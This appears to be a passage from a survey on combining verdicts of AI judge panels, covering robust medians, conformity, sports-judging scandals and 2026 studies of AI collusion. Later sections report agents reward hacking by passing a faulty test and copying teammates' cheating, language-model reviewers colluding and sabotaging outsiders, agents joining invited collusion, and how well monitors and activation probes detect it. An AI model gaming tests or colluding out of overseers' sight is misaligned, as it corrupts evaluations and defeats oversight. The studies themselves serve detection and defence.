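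The geometric median doesn't change when the fifth judge moves from (4, 4) to (5, 5), because the judge still pulls it in the same direction. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) gives the general rule that moving a point directly away from the geometric median doesn't change the median.

Acharya and colleagues illustrate the same advantage with a different, less convincing example. The true scores are (2.5, 2.5), three sound judges give scores close to these, and a corrupted judge gives (0, 5). Acharya and colleagues say that separate medians do not detect the corruption because 0 and 5 are both on the scale. But a median can resist an outlier without detecting it. If the sound judges all give exactly (2.5, 2.5), the separate medians are also (2.5, 2.5), and only the mean moves, to about (1.9, 3.1).

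### Computing it by reweighting

No formula gives the geometric median directly, but a computer can find it by repeated averaging:

1. Start from the ordinary mean.
2. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current result.
3. Take the weighted average, and repeat until the result stops moving.

In the example with (4, 4), the first result is (2.80, 2.80). The two judges nearest to it then get about 31 per cent of the weight each, the generous judge gets 15 per cent, and the two outer judges get 12 per cent each. The next result is (2.72, 2.72), and the process then settles at (2.70, 2.70). If a result lands exactly on a judge's scores, the program uses a tiny distance instead of zero. The calculation takes microseconds, compared with the seconds a model needs to judge an answer.

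The weights depend only on distance, so the two sound judges with the most one-sided views get less weight than the corrupted one. The method limits the influence of any distant judge without identifying which judges are bad.

### When each median is better

Suppose that at least a share $1-a$ of the judges are within a distance $r$ of the true scores, where $a$ is less than one half. Then the geometric median is within

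$$\frac{1-a}{\sqrt{1-2a}}\; r$$

of the true scores, whatever the other judges do. With one corrupted judge out of three, the factor is 1.15. If the two sound judges are within 0.5 points of the truth, the geometric median is within 0.58. Separate medians can be up to 0.71 points off in the same situation, because they may combine one sound judge's error on the first attribute with the other's error on the second.

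With three or more attributes, taking the median of each one separately can also produce a result that makes no sense as a compromise. If three judges score an answer (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), each rates it excellent on one attribute, but the separate medians are (0, 0, 0). The geometric median is (1.67, 1.67, 1.67).

Taking a separate median for each attribute works better than the geometric median when errors affect scattered single scores instead of whole judges. If each score independently has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong and there are $d$ attributes, a judge has at least one wrong score with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^d$. With five attributes and a 15 per cent error rate, this is 56 per cent. Most judges then have at least one wrong score, so the geometric median's guarantee no longer holds, but only 15 per cent of the scores in each separate median are wrong.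 Raymaekers and Rousseeuw therefore recommend combining robust estimates for each variable for errors of this kind.

The choice therefore depends on how judges fail. A refusal or a hijacked prompt usually spoils all of a judge's scores, which favours the geometric median. A judge that misunderstands a single attribute spoils only that score, and taking a separate median for each attribute keeps the error from affecting the others.

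Neither choice makes the geometric median safe against a judge that tries to steer the result. El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain that with two or more attributes the median isn't strategy-proof, meaning that a judge can gain by misreporting its scores. A judge gains nothing by exaggerating its scores in the direction it already pulls, but it can change that direction by misreporting the balance between attributes. In a simple example, this brings the result about 1.15 times closer to the judge's preferred one, and in contrived cases the gain has no limit.

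### The RoPoLL experiments

Acharya and colleagues tested the mean, separate medians and the geometric median on four panels of three judges. They used three datasets:

- HelpSteer 2 supplied 1,000 answers that people had scored from 0 to 4 on five attributes.
- UltraFeedback supplied 1,000 answers with scores from 1 to 5 on four attributes, but the reference scores came from GPT-4.
- HelpSteer 3 supplied 100 pairs of answers, with a single number from −4 to 4 for which answer was better. With only one number, the geometric median is just the ordinary median.

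The researchers then replaced between 0 and 50 per cent of the judges' scores, chosen at random, with corrupted ones. They measured root-mean-square error, which squares the errors before averaging them and so gives large errors extra weight.

| Type of corruption | What replaces the judge's scores | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every attribute | Within 0.3 points |
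| Inverted | High scores become low and low scores high | Within 0.3 points |
| Random extremes | Each attribute gets the top or bottom score at random | About 19 per cent less error |
| Far outside the scale | Wildly varying values centred 10 points above the true score | 10 to 1,000 times less error |

The 19 per cent figure comes from a panel with 38 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size), tested on HelpSteer 2 with 30 per cent corruption. The geometric median had an error of 1.18, compared with about 1.45 for the mean of the same three judges. Separate medians also did worse than the geometric median on random extremes, but about as well on the other types of corruption.

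The same panel beat Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, whose error was 1.55. The comparison favours the panel, because the researchers also corrupted 30 per cent of the large judge's scores, and a single judge has no other judges' scores to offset the corrupted ones.

A control experiment replaced judges' scores with the true score plus random noise that had a standard deviation of 0.8. All three rules became more accurate as the share of replaced scores grew, presumably because this noise was smaller than the judges' own errors. The mean did slightly better than the others. When errors are random and centre on the truth, a distant score still carries information, and giving it less weight wastes some of it. The loss of accuracy is usually small. With no added corruption, the geometric median's error was typically 0.9 per cent higher than the mean's, and at most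 6.4 per cent higher.

### Can one bad judge do unlimited damage?

Acharya and colleagues say in their conference abstract that averaging allows "unbounded bias from even a single corrupted judge". Their full paper adds that a bigger panel doesn't help. Both claims are true only if a judge can give scores outside the scale.

A single bad judge does less damage on a larger panel. On a scale from 0 to $K$, one judge can move the mean of $N$ judges by at most $K/N$, by changing its score from one end of the scale to the other. On a scale from 0 to 4, that is 1.33 points with three judges and 0.44 with nine.

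The paper's proof avoids this limit by letting the corrupted score grow with the number of judges. If one of three judges fails 10 per cent of the time, its corrupted score must be 60 points above the true one to raise the panel's mean by 2 points on average. A program can reject any score outside the scale or replace it with the nearest end of the scale (clipping).

Breakdown points need the same caution, since nothing can push a result arbitrarily far on a scale with fixed limits. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that the definition has to change when the quantity is bounded. For a panel, it is more useful to ask how many corrupted judges it takes to move the result by an amount that matters.

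A weaker version of the claim is correct. If every judge fails with probability $\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to $K$, the mean's bias can be as large as $\varepsilon K$ and doesn't shrink as the panel grows. With a 10 per cent failure rate on a scale from 0 to 4, the bias can reach 0.4 points. That could easily change a ranking if some models' answers cause more failures than others'.

Adding judges doesn't eliminate the geometric median's error either. The full paper's corrected bound on that error stays at a level that depends on how widely the sound judges' scores vary. The abstract says that the error shrinks steadily as the panel grows, but the full paper calls an earlier theorem to that effect incorrect.

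### Which gains survive clipping

The largest gains come from tests in which the corrupted scores fall far outside the scale. On HelpSteer 2 with 40 per cent corruption of this kind, the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's about 9.2, a ratio of roughly 540. But the scale is only 4 points wide, so giving every answer the same score would have beaten both rules. Clipping scores to the scale would turn most of the corrupted values into top marks and most of the rest into zeros, and the gap would probably shrink to about the size seen in the other tests.

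The real judges did not produce such values either. Across about 28,000 sets of scores, none went more than one point outside its scale, and the furthest was a −1 on HelpSteer 2.

The 19 per cent gain on random extremes does survive, because all those scores are on the scale, but it required corruption in 30 per cent of cases, far above the average rate of unreadable output. Acharya and colleagues didn't measure how often judges really confuse attributes in this way, and they call a large test on natural failures the most important next step.

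The gain against zeros also remains, but it is small. Organisers can do better by having the program detect when it has failed to read a score, then ask the judge again or leave the score out. If it leaves the score out, it should first correct for how strict each judge is, as with recusal.

Jain and colleagues show how much such repairs can matter. Their 14 judges labelled feedback on students' programs as valid or invalid. A majority rule accepted feedback only if at least eight judges called it valid, so missing labels counted against it. For each of six models, the researchers compared the share of feedback that the panel accepted with the share that human experts considered valid. The largest difference was 14.8 percentage points. It fell to 4.8 points, with the same judges and voting rule, after they matched up labels that were worded differently and reduced the missing ones from 9.7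 to 3.5 per cent.

The geometric median still looks like a reasonable default for panels that score several attributes. It does little harm when judges work properly, and it protects against failures that a program can't detect, such as plausible scores on the wrong attributes. But organisers should clip scores and handle missing ones before computing it.

### With three judges, only one can fail

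All four panels in the RoPoLL experiments had three members, so the guarantee covers one corrupted judge per answer. If each judge independently fails 30 per cent of the time, at least two of the three fail on 22 per cent of answers, and no rule can guarantee a good result on those answers. A majority fails on 16 per cent of answers with five judges and on 10 per cent with nine.

At natural failure rates the risk looks much smaller. If each judge's output is unreadable 3.4 per cent of the time and judges fail independently, two out of three fail together on about one answer in 300. The actual rate is probably higher, because judges tend to fail on the same answers.

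Acharya and colleagues measured whether judges err together by recording whether each judge's scores fell within a set distance of the reference. These yes-or-no results had an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.53 between pairs of judges, depending on the dataset and the distance. At the widest distance, about 10 per cent of judges' scores fell outside. Two judges who each fall outside 10 per cent of the time would both do so on 1 per cent of answers if their errors were independent, but on about 5 per cent with the measured correlation.

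Some of this correlation may come from errors in the reference scores. If the human annotators misjudged an answer, all the sound judges will appear to be wrong together. Yet *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that highly accurate judges made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Majority voting has the same limit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority vote withstands changes to the input, such as a prompt injection, as long as more than half of the judges still give the right verdict. In its experiments, panels resisted such changes better than single judges did. A panel offers little protection against a response crafted to fool every judge.

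### When the outlier is right

Every rule in this section gives less influence to judges whose scores differ from the rest, on the assumption that most judges are reliable. If only one of five ski jumping judges sees a jumper's hand touch the snow and deducts points for it, trimming removes the only correct mark.

AI panels can make this mistake often, because many AI judges are too lenient. Most of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges accepted over 96 per cent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. The judges who objected to invalid feedback were usually a minority, so a majority vote rejected only 19.2 per cent of it.

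The researchers got better results with a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. This caught only 30.9 per cent of the invalid feedback but accepted 95.5 per cent of the valid feedback. The largest error in a model's estimated share of valid feedback fell from 4.8 to 2.8 percentage points. Missing labels made little difference, because the rule counts only explicit objections.

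*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined errors in a panel of three judges that checked factual claims against conflicting evidence. The judges could report the conflict instead of choosing a side. In 27 cases the panel wrongly chose a side. All three judges made this mistake in 14 of them. In the other 13, one judge declined to choose a side and the other two outvoted it. A better aggregation rule could have helped only in those 13 cases.

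A single judge's warning can also be worth following in legal work. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) had AI judges give a colour label to each point in legal answers, and tried four ways of combining the judges. The best method labelled a point red if any judge had marked it red, and otherwise used the majority label.

A rule that lets one judge overrule the rest fails when that judge is broken. If a model's unreadable output counts as a rejection, that model can veto every answer it fails to score. A compromise is to require several rejections, such as four out of 14. Three judges that reject everything then can't block a good answer by themselves, and four sound judges can still block a bad one when the other ten approve everything.

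The right threshold depends on which failure is more common. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose theirs, because the judges' scores alone don't show whether a lone dissenter is broken or has detected something the others missed.

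## Conformity and collusion among judges

Agreement between judges is evidence of quality only if they reached it separately. Suppose an answer deserves 3 out of 5 and all five judges give it 4. Four of them may have seen the first judge's score and followed it, all five may have agreed beforehand to help whoever wrote the answer, or each may have overlooked the same error. Every rule that averages or ranks the scores returns 4 in all three cases, so no one can tell from the scores for one answer which of them occurred.

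### Copying, a deal or the same mistake

Judges conform when they copy one another, collude when they agree to coordinate their verdicts, and share an error when they make the same mistake independently. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change what the judges can see or who is on the panel.

| Cause of agreement | Hide the judges' scores from one another | Remove a judge who has a stake in one competitor |
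|---|---|---|
| Copying | Agreement falls | The others' scores change only if they could see that judge's |
| A deal | Agreement remains if the judges made the deal beforehand | The others' scores for that competitor change |
| The same mistake | Agreement remains | The others' scores stay the same |

The second test requires that judges can't see each other's scores. Otherwise, they could copy a high mark from the competitor's compatriot, and the result would look like a deal.

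### Judges who see their colleagues' marks

In many sports, judges see their colleagues' marks after each performance, a practice called open feedback. *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping* (Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues, 2006) tested its effect on 27 certified rope skipping judges. Panels of up to five judges scored 30 videotaped performances in two phases of 15. In each phase, judges on some panels saw their colleagues' marks and judges on the others did not.

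In the first phase, feedback brought the marks within a panel closer together. The conformity ended when the feedback stopped. The researchers concluded that judges had conformed mainly to avoid standing out, which psychologists call normative influence.

In an experiment of the same design, 23 Flemish gymnastics judges scored 30 vaults. Feedback again reduced the differences between judges, but this time the conformity continued after the feedback stopped. This suggests informational influence, meaning that judges who were unsure of the right mark learned a standard from their colleagues and kept using it.

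The contrast between the two sports is weak evidence, because 23 judges in panels of up to five may have formed only five panels, spread over four combinations of conditions. The basic effect seems better supported, since it appeared in both experiments and in judo, where 20 judges scoring ambiguous scenes departed from the referee's score at least 10 per cent less often when they knew that score.

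Conformity can improve the marks if judges copy one who has a better standard than they do. But it also makes agreement a poor guide to accuracy, and it can hide a judge who isn't really judging. BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* (2018) describes an Italian skating judge whom the ISU suspended for two years after a video appeared to show him copying marks. The ISU's software flags marks far from the panel's average, so it doesn't catch copied ones.

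### AI judges who read each other's verdicts

The damage from conformity depends on when the judges see the scores. If all of them first form an opinion and then move the same fraction of the way towards the panel's average, the average doesn't change. If they score in turn, the first judge gains influence. Let judge $k$ honestly favour the score $x_k$ but report

$$r_k = (1-w)\,x_k + w\,\bar r_{k-1},$$

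where $\bar r_{k-1}$ is the average of the reports so far and $w$ is the weight the judge puts on them. The first judge reports $x_1$. With five judges and $w = 0.5$, the first judge's opinion makes up 49 per cent of the panel's mean instead of 20 per cent, and the last judge's only 10 per cent. If the judges' own errors are independent, the random error of the mean is 24 per cent larger than with five judges who score separately. The reports are nevertheless closer together, so the panel looks more reliable than it is.

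A second risk of discussion is that a judge may read something false. Shu (2026) tested this in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* with seven models, each from a different developer. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and two answers, and had to pick the better answer. Before deciding, the judge read a short statement about the image that the prompt attributed to another panel member.

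On the larger of two datasets, judges abandoned 23.6 per cent of their correct verdicts after seeing another judge's genuine mistake, and 35.4 per cent after seeing a plausible but deliberately wrong statement from an outside model. The outside model's statements were written to be concise and confident, so their style may explain part of this difference. Across both datasets, the share of correct verdicts abandoned ranged from 17.1 per cent for the most resistant judge to 47.9 per cent for the least resistant.

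Judges seemed to react to a statement's content rather than its supposed source. When Shu attributed a judge's own earlier statement to a colleague, the share of correct verdicts that the statement overturned changed by only 0.17 percentage points. This looks more like the informational influence among the gymnastics judges than a fear of standing out.

Shu's remedy first asks each judge about the image, before showing it the two answers or any other judge's opinion. A program then compares each quoted statement with the majority view in the other judges' blind votes, and discards the statement if they conflict. This blocked 84.9 per cent of the forgeries and wrongly discarded 4.9 per cent of the genuine, correct statements. The net loss of accuracy from forgeries fell from 20.3 percentage points to 0.5.

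The check depends on the blind majority being right. If most of the judges share an error, the check will accept a forgery that repeats it and reject a correct objection. The quotations also may not be worth protecting, since genuine statements from other judges raised accuracy by about one percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If an organiser can collect independent verdicts, combining them directly seems simpler and safer.

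### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also pick up misconduct from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. A cheating agent wrote code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

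When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could open a file that listed what their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the code had been accepted. In the first round, 33 per cent of the agents in teams cheated.

Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence with an empty file, 30 out of 68 cheated. The file was also empty in the teams' first round, so those agents had nobody to copy. They were responding separately to the same prompt rather than conforming, so this case belongs in the third row of the table above.

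Agents did later copy each other's cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and the rate was not much lower when the cheat was rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. These agents were writing code, not judging it, but a panel whose members can read a log of earlier verdicts has a similar structure. If the log shows that a careless verdict was accepted, the other judges may become careless too.

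### The skating scandals of 1998 and 2002

Judges who collude don't need to see one another's marks during the event, because they have already agreed on them. At the 1998 Winter Olympics, a judge recorded a colleague from Ukraine announcing how he planned to rank the skaters, as Zitzewitz recounts in his study of skating's reforms.

The larger scandal came in the pairs event at Salt Lake City in 2002. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), the Canadian pair, Jamie Salé and David Pelletier, skated flawlessly in the final while the Russian favourites faltered. Five of the nine judges still placed the Russians first, which gave them the gold medal.

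Soon afterwards, the French judge said she had put the Russians first under pressure from her own federation, which wanted help for a French ice dance couple in return (Trevino, 2022, *French Judge Admits Favoring Russian Figure Skaters in Winter Olympics*). She later withdrew the statement. Olympic officials awarded a second gold medal for the event to the Canadians.

*Judging Debacle in Pairs Figure Skating* reports that the statistician John Michael Linacre analysed the marks and found that the Russian, Ukrainian, French and Polish judges formed a bloc, though the marks could not prove a deal. The Polish and Ukrainian judges were more lenient towards the Russians than towards their own skaters. Ordinary national bias doesn't explain that, but a shared taste for the Russian style might. Linacre thought that correcting for the judges' biases would have made the Canadians the winners, but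 other statisticians were less sure.

### Why five judges out of nine were enough

Under the rules of the time, a judge's marks served only to rank the skaters. A pair won if five of the nine judges ranked it first, even if the other four ranked it last. Four colluding judges therefore couldn't outvote the other five, however extreme their marks were, but five colluding judges had complete control of the result.

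Suppose honest judges score the better pair 0.3 marks higher than the weaker pair. The table shows how much higher each colluder must score the weaker pair to make it win, if the rule combines the nine judges' margins between the two pairs.

| Rule | Four colluders | Five colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Can't win | Any margin |
| Mean | More than 0.375 | More than 0.24 |
| Trimmed mean | More than 0.40 | More than 0.225 |

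When a panel averages its judges' margins, an extra colluder makes manipulation easier, but the colluders must still exaggerate enough to outweigh the honest judges. With a majority vote, five colluders can win by the smallest possible margin. Trimming helps slightly against four colluders. It hurts slightly against five, because dropping one honest margin and one false one increases the false margins' share of the total.

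Majority rule may also encourage deals. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions*, Zitzewitz says that discarding outlying opinions makes it easier for a panel to fall into vote trading. This is probably because a judge who can achieve little alone has more to gain from finding partners. The median is therefore a good defence against one judge who exaggerates, but it can make a bloc more valuable. It is hard to tell which danger matters more without knowing whether the judges can make and keep promises to each other.

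### Trading votes in skating, cancelling bias in ski jumping

Zitzewitz (2006) found signs of vote trading and bloc judging in figure skating well beyond the 2002 pairs event. Skaters scored higher when a compatriot was on the panel, and most of that gain came from the other judges. Shared taste doesn't easily explain this, since the other judges' taste shouldn't depend on who else is on the panel.

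To look for blocs, Zitzewitz took the ten countries with the most competitors and tried every way of dividing them into two groups. The division that best fit the data put Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in one bloc and France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in the other, with China and Japan in neither. He excluded the 2002 pairs event, so the scandal itself did not produce the pattern. But the method can't show which marks were right. If eastern skaters score lower when more western judges are present, the western judges may be marking them down, or the other judges may have been marking them up.

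Judges can also make deals across events, as they supposedly did in 2002. In data from 2003 to 2009, Zitzewitz found that having a compatriot on the panel for a different discipline raised a skater's marks by 0.09 points, about a quarter of the 0.39-point gain from having one on the skater's own panel. The judge on the other panel never marked the skater, so direct favouritism can't explain the 0.09-point gain.

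Ski jumping judges behave differently. The other four judges lower their marks very slightly when a jumper has a compatriot on the panel, which leaves the jumper no better off, according to Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*. On a plain average, if the compatriot adds 0.2 points, the others can cancel it by each taking off 0.05. (Krumer and colleagues found no significant compensation in later data.)

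This compensation is fair only if the compatriot really is biased. A jumper whose compatriot judges honestly would lose 0.05 points from each of four judges for no reason. A panel of AI judges could not easily compensate in this way, because each judge would need to know who else was on the panel and how biased they were. A program can use that information to correct the scores afterwards, so that the judges don't have to guess.

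Zitzewitz attributes the contrast between the sports partly to incentives. The international federation picks Olympic ski jumping judges, while national federations pick skating judges and may expect something in return. He also mentions culture, meaning whether colleagues admire or look down on a skilled vote trader.

### Secret marks and judges dropped at random

The ISU introduced its reform in two stages. From the 2002/03 season, it stopped publishing which judge had given which mark, and it counted the marks of only some judges, chosen at random. Over the next two seasons, it replaced the old marks out of 6.0 with the points system that skating still uses in revised form, and replaced majority rule with a trimmed mean. The panel at major championships grew from 9 judges to 14 and then shrank to 12. From the panel of 12, the ISU dropped the marks of three judges at random before trimming.

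The ISU introduced secrecy because it lets a judge break a corrupt promise without the other party finding out, which makes such promises less valuable. It introduced random selection so that a coalition can't be certain how many of its members' scores will count.

The second argument is true but incomplete. Suppose that a majority of the nine counted judges decided the result, as under the old rule. A coalition would need eight of the 12 judges to be sure of winning. But smaller coalitions would also have a chance:

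| Colluders among 12 judges | All 12 count | Nine drawn at random count |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Can't win | Win in 16% of draws |
| 6 | Tie | Win in 50% of draws |
| 7 | Always win | Win in 84% of draws |
| 8 | Always win | Always win |

Random selection lowers a large coalition's chance of success but gives a small one some chance. Enlarging the panel alone would have fully protected skating against five colluders. The numbers would differ under the trimmed mean that skating adopted, but randomly dropping judges can still remove honest ones and leave the coalition intact.

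It also adds noise. If judges' marks for a performance have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the mean of nine marks drawn from 12 differs from the mean of all 12 by a random amount with standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{9}-\tfrac{1}{12}} = \frac{\sigma}{6}.$$

Figure skating uses 12 judges but gets the precision of only nine, and this can change the rankings. In Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance*, the Yale statistician John Emerson says that only 50 of the 220 possible panels at the 2006 European Championships would have produced the same order of women after the short programme. That figure may sound worse than it is, since the ranking counts as different even if only two neighbours far down the list swap places. But medals were affected too, as the silver and bronze medallists in pairs at that year's World Championships would have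 changed places if every judge's scores had counted.

In 2010 the ISU began shuffling the order in which it listed the judges' marks, which made such calculations impossible. It had already altered some older results to hide which judge had given which mark and which country each judge represented. Zitzewitz sees these steps as attempts to hide evidence of bias, because they would not have hindered insiders who wanted to enforce a deal.

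### Did secrecy reduce favouritism?

Anonymous marks can't be compared judge by judge, but they still reveal the total compatriot effect. Zitzewitz measured it in three sets of competitions:

- 16 events from 2000 to 2002, with named marks and the old scoring
- 23 events from 2002 to 2004, with secret marks and the old scoring
- 107 events from 2003 to 2009, with secret marks and the new scoring

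The first two differ mainly in secrecy, random selection and panel size. The compatriot effect rose by about 20 per cent from the first to the second. The rise was not statistically significant, but the average panel had grown from 8.4 to 11.1 judges, which should have made the effect smaller by diluting the compatriot's own mark.

Under the new scoring, the compatriot effect on total scores was slightly larger than before the scandal when measured against the differences between skaters, which matter most for the ranking, and slightly smaller when measured against the differences between judges' marks for the same performance. Skaters also gained from having compatriots on other panels, which suggests that vote trading continued as well.

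The study shows that secrecy produced no visible fall in favouritism, although that was its purpose. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* says that the reforms "actually increased favoritism and dirty deals", but the data don't support so firm a claim. The 20 per cent rise wasn't significant, so it is compatible with no change, and there was no comparable sport without a reform to serve as a control.

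Secrecy may have made deals harder to enforce but left judges freer to favour their compatriots. The compatriot effect combines these two changes, so it could stay about the same if they offset each other. Anonymous marks offer no direct way to separate them.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

The argument for keeping judges' marks secret is the same as the argument for a secret ballot. A judge whose federation can see every mark may fear not being appointed again, and colluders who can see each other's marks can punish anyone who breaks the deal. Economists similarly argue that price-fixing is easier when firms can see one another's prices.

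Opponents reply that secrecy also shields judges from scrutiny by everyone else. Sonia Bianchetti, a former judge and ISU committee chair, told BuzzFeed News that anonymous judging was "the worst mistake ever made by the ISU". The ISU promised to monitor judges internally, but Zitzewitz concludes that this was not effective enough. Anyone can analyse public marks, and competing analysts can correct each other, whereas a single internal monitor may have reasons to keep quiet.

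The disagreement is about who gains more from seeing the marks. Insiders who run a deal will go to some trouble to learn them, and may have other ways to do so. Small obstacles, such as results scattered over hundreds of web pages, deter outsiders. Zitzewitz therefore proposes publishing all the marks as a single dataset, which would help outside analysts a great deal but colluders very little.

Skating eventually ended anonymous judging. In June 2014, the United States, Greece and Russia proposed ending anonymity, and a majority of ISU members voted for it, according to Around the Rings' *ISU upholds election changes* (2021). But the proposal needed two thirds and narrowly failed, as Smith (2014) reports in *South Korea embraces anonymous judging at ISU Congress*. South Korea voted to keep anonymity, even though two million people had signed a Korean petition against the result of that year's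 Olympic women's event. Two years later, members voted almost unanimously for named marks, which returned in the 2016/17 season.

By the end of 2017, BuzzFeed News had collected enough marks to identify 27 judges who favored competitors from their own country so consistently that chance would produce the pattern less than once in 100,000 cases.

Attaching judges' names to their marks doesn't make a deal easy to recognise, however. One judge told BuzzFeed News about panels on which five or six members had agreed how to mark a team. A judge who stays out of such a deal "can look like they're biased when in fact they are not". Comparing each judge's marks with those of the rest of the panel can identify a lone biased judge, but when a majority colludes, it singles out the honest judges instead.

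There is less reason to hide an AI panel's scores from outsiders, because no federation reappoints models for their loyalty. Since the case for hiding scores from the other judges is still strong, an organiser can keep every verdict private until all the judges have voted and then publish each one with the judge's name.

### Rings of reviewers in simulated conferences

Most 2026 research on AI collusion uses simulations, some of which closely resemble judging. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated scientific conferences at which every author also reviews other people's papers. Members of a collusion ring gave each other's papers the top score. The agents followed numerical rules in most of the simulations, and language models made the decisions in the other 90.

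Trimming was a weak defence. With four reviewers per paper, dropping the highest and lowest scores removed only 31 per cent of a ring's advantage in reviewer pools of 50. Assigning reviewers at random worked far better in large pools. If a paper gets $R$ reviewers from $A-1$ candidates, of whom $m$ are the author's allies, the chance that at least one ally reviews it is

$$1-\binom{A-1-m}{R}\bigg/\binom{A-1}{R} \;\le\; \frac{Rm}{A-1}.$$

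If each paper gets four randomly assigned reviewers, the chance that a paper by a member of a five-person ring gets at least one reviewer from the ring is 15 per cent in a pool of 100 people but less than 0.2 per cent in a pool of 10,000. The protection of a large pool disappears when reviewers can influence which papers they get. In the pool of 10,000, a ring of 20 got 0.24 per cent of its papers accepted through collusion under random assignment, and 71 per cent when the conference granted 30 per cent of allies' requests to review each other.

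Choosing judges at random therefore helps more than discarding their marks at random. Skating applied randomness to a panel of 12, of which a coalition of five is already a large share. An AI benchmark could draw a different panel for each answer, but it would need many more suitable models than the three or four that most panels use.

Language models acting as reviewers in the simulation could mark down rivals' papers, and ring members did so more than others. The prompt partly explains this, because it told them to maximise the whole ring's acceptances. But the difference remained when Li and colleagues told ring members to count only their own papers. DeepSeek's model marked down outsiders in 39 per cent of cases when it belonged to a ring and 12 per cent when it didn't. For Qwen's model, the figures were 26 and 15 per cent. Numerical agents with the same goal showed no such difference,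 so belonging to a group seems to have made the language models treat outsiders more harshly.

### Collusion that nobody asked for

In the ring simulation, the researchers created the rings and offered sabotage as an option. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did less to encourage collusion. Groups of AI agents had to divide up tasks so that the whole group did as well as possible. Two of the agents also had a private channel that the others couldn't read, but nothing in the prompt suggested a separate goal.

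Most of the 19 models showed what the paper calls unprompted collusion, which it measured from the agents' actions and an AI judge's reading of their messages. But one example that the paper labels unprompted looks like ordinary teamwork, since one agent tells another which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues also found that agents who planned to collude often did not act on the plan, so a count of suspicious messages would overstate the harm.

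A third experiment, in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), comes closest to a judging committee. Groups of three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence supported. In one version, some agents received a private invitation to push the weaker option, with a note that the choice was theirs. Of 2,362 such agents, 76 per cent agreed in private or voted for the weaker option, including 29 per cent who did both.

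Mohsin and Rahman also list earlier reports of collusion that nobody had requested, among agents that developers had trained against an overseer, AI trading agents, and agents that review each other's work. In the experiments described here, though, the agents had a private channel, a ready-made alliance or an invitation. An ordinary AI panel has none of these. Its judges score answers in separate calls and never communicate, so they are much more likely to agree because they make the same mistakes than because they collude.

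### Detecting collusion before the vote

Researchers have reported detectors that identify colluding agents almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman found that much of this success came from how the tests were set up. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

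Two AI judges each detected collusion with an AUROC of 0.97 when they read the committee's discussion and votes, but only 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote. The votes helped so much because the test counts only successful collusion, which always includes votes for the colluders' option. A rule that flags any such vote scores 0.99 without using the discussion at all. Applying that rule requires knowing which option the colluders wanted, which a real organiser wouldn't know.

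An AUROC of 0.67 is too low for an alarm. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of honest committees, the better AI judge caught 25 per cent of the collusion attempts. If one committee in 100 colludes, then out of 10,000 committees the alarm would flag 25 of the 100 colluding ones and 99 honest ones. In more than half of the attempts, the discussion contained no open argument for the colluders' option, which limits what any reader of the conversation can detect.

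Another kind of detector, called a probe, reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. The best probe caught 86 per cent of attempts before the vote at the same rate of false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman suspected that it was detecting the instruction to collude rather than the decision to obey it, so they added agents that had received the same instruction and refused. The probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly when the text included the instruction, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 once they removed the instruction and the private messages.

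A probe trained on agents' free choices did better on this test, at 0.73, which suggests that the activations contain some trace of the decision. Used as an alarm, it caught 45 per cent of attempts. Probes also identified agents whose goal came from training rather than a prompt, with an AUROC of 0.995, though they may have detected some other effect of that training. All of these methods need access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for the proprietary models on many panels.

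### Removing a suspected group

An organiser with a long record of scores can look for collusion in the results instead. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) remove all the reviews by a suspected group and recalculate which papers would be accepted. If the group's own papers do much worse without its reviews, the group had an unusual influence in its own favour. A second test is whether competitors' scores rise without the group's reviews, and a third is whether reviewers disagree unusually strongly about the group's papers.

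Removing any group changes something, so the method compares the suspects with randomly chosen groups of the same size. If $T$ random groups are tried and $k$ of them have at least as much influence as the suspects, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+k}{1+T}.$$

If four of 999 random groups match the suspects, $p$ is 0.005. Rabinovitz and colleagues tested the method on data from the ICLR 2021 conference, which had 2,594 submissions. Nobody knows who colluded there, so they inserted simulated collusion and checked whether the method found it.

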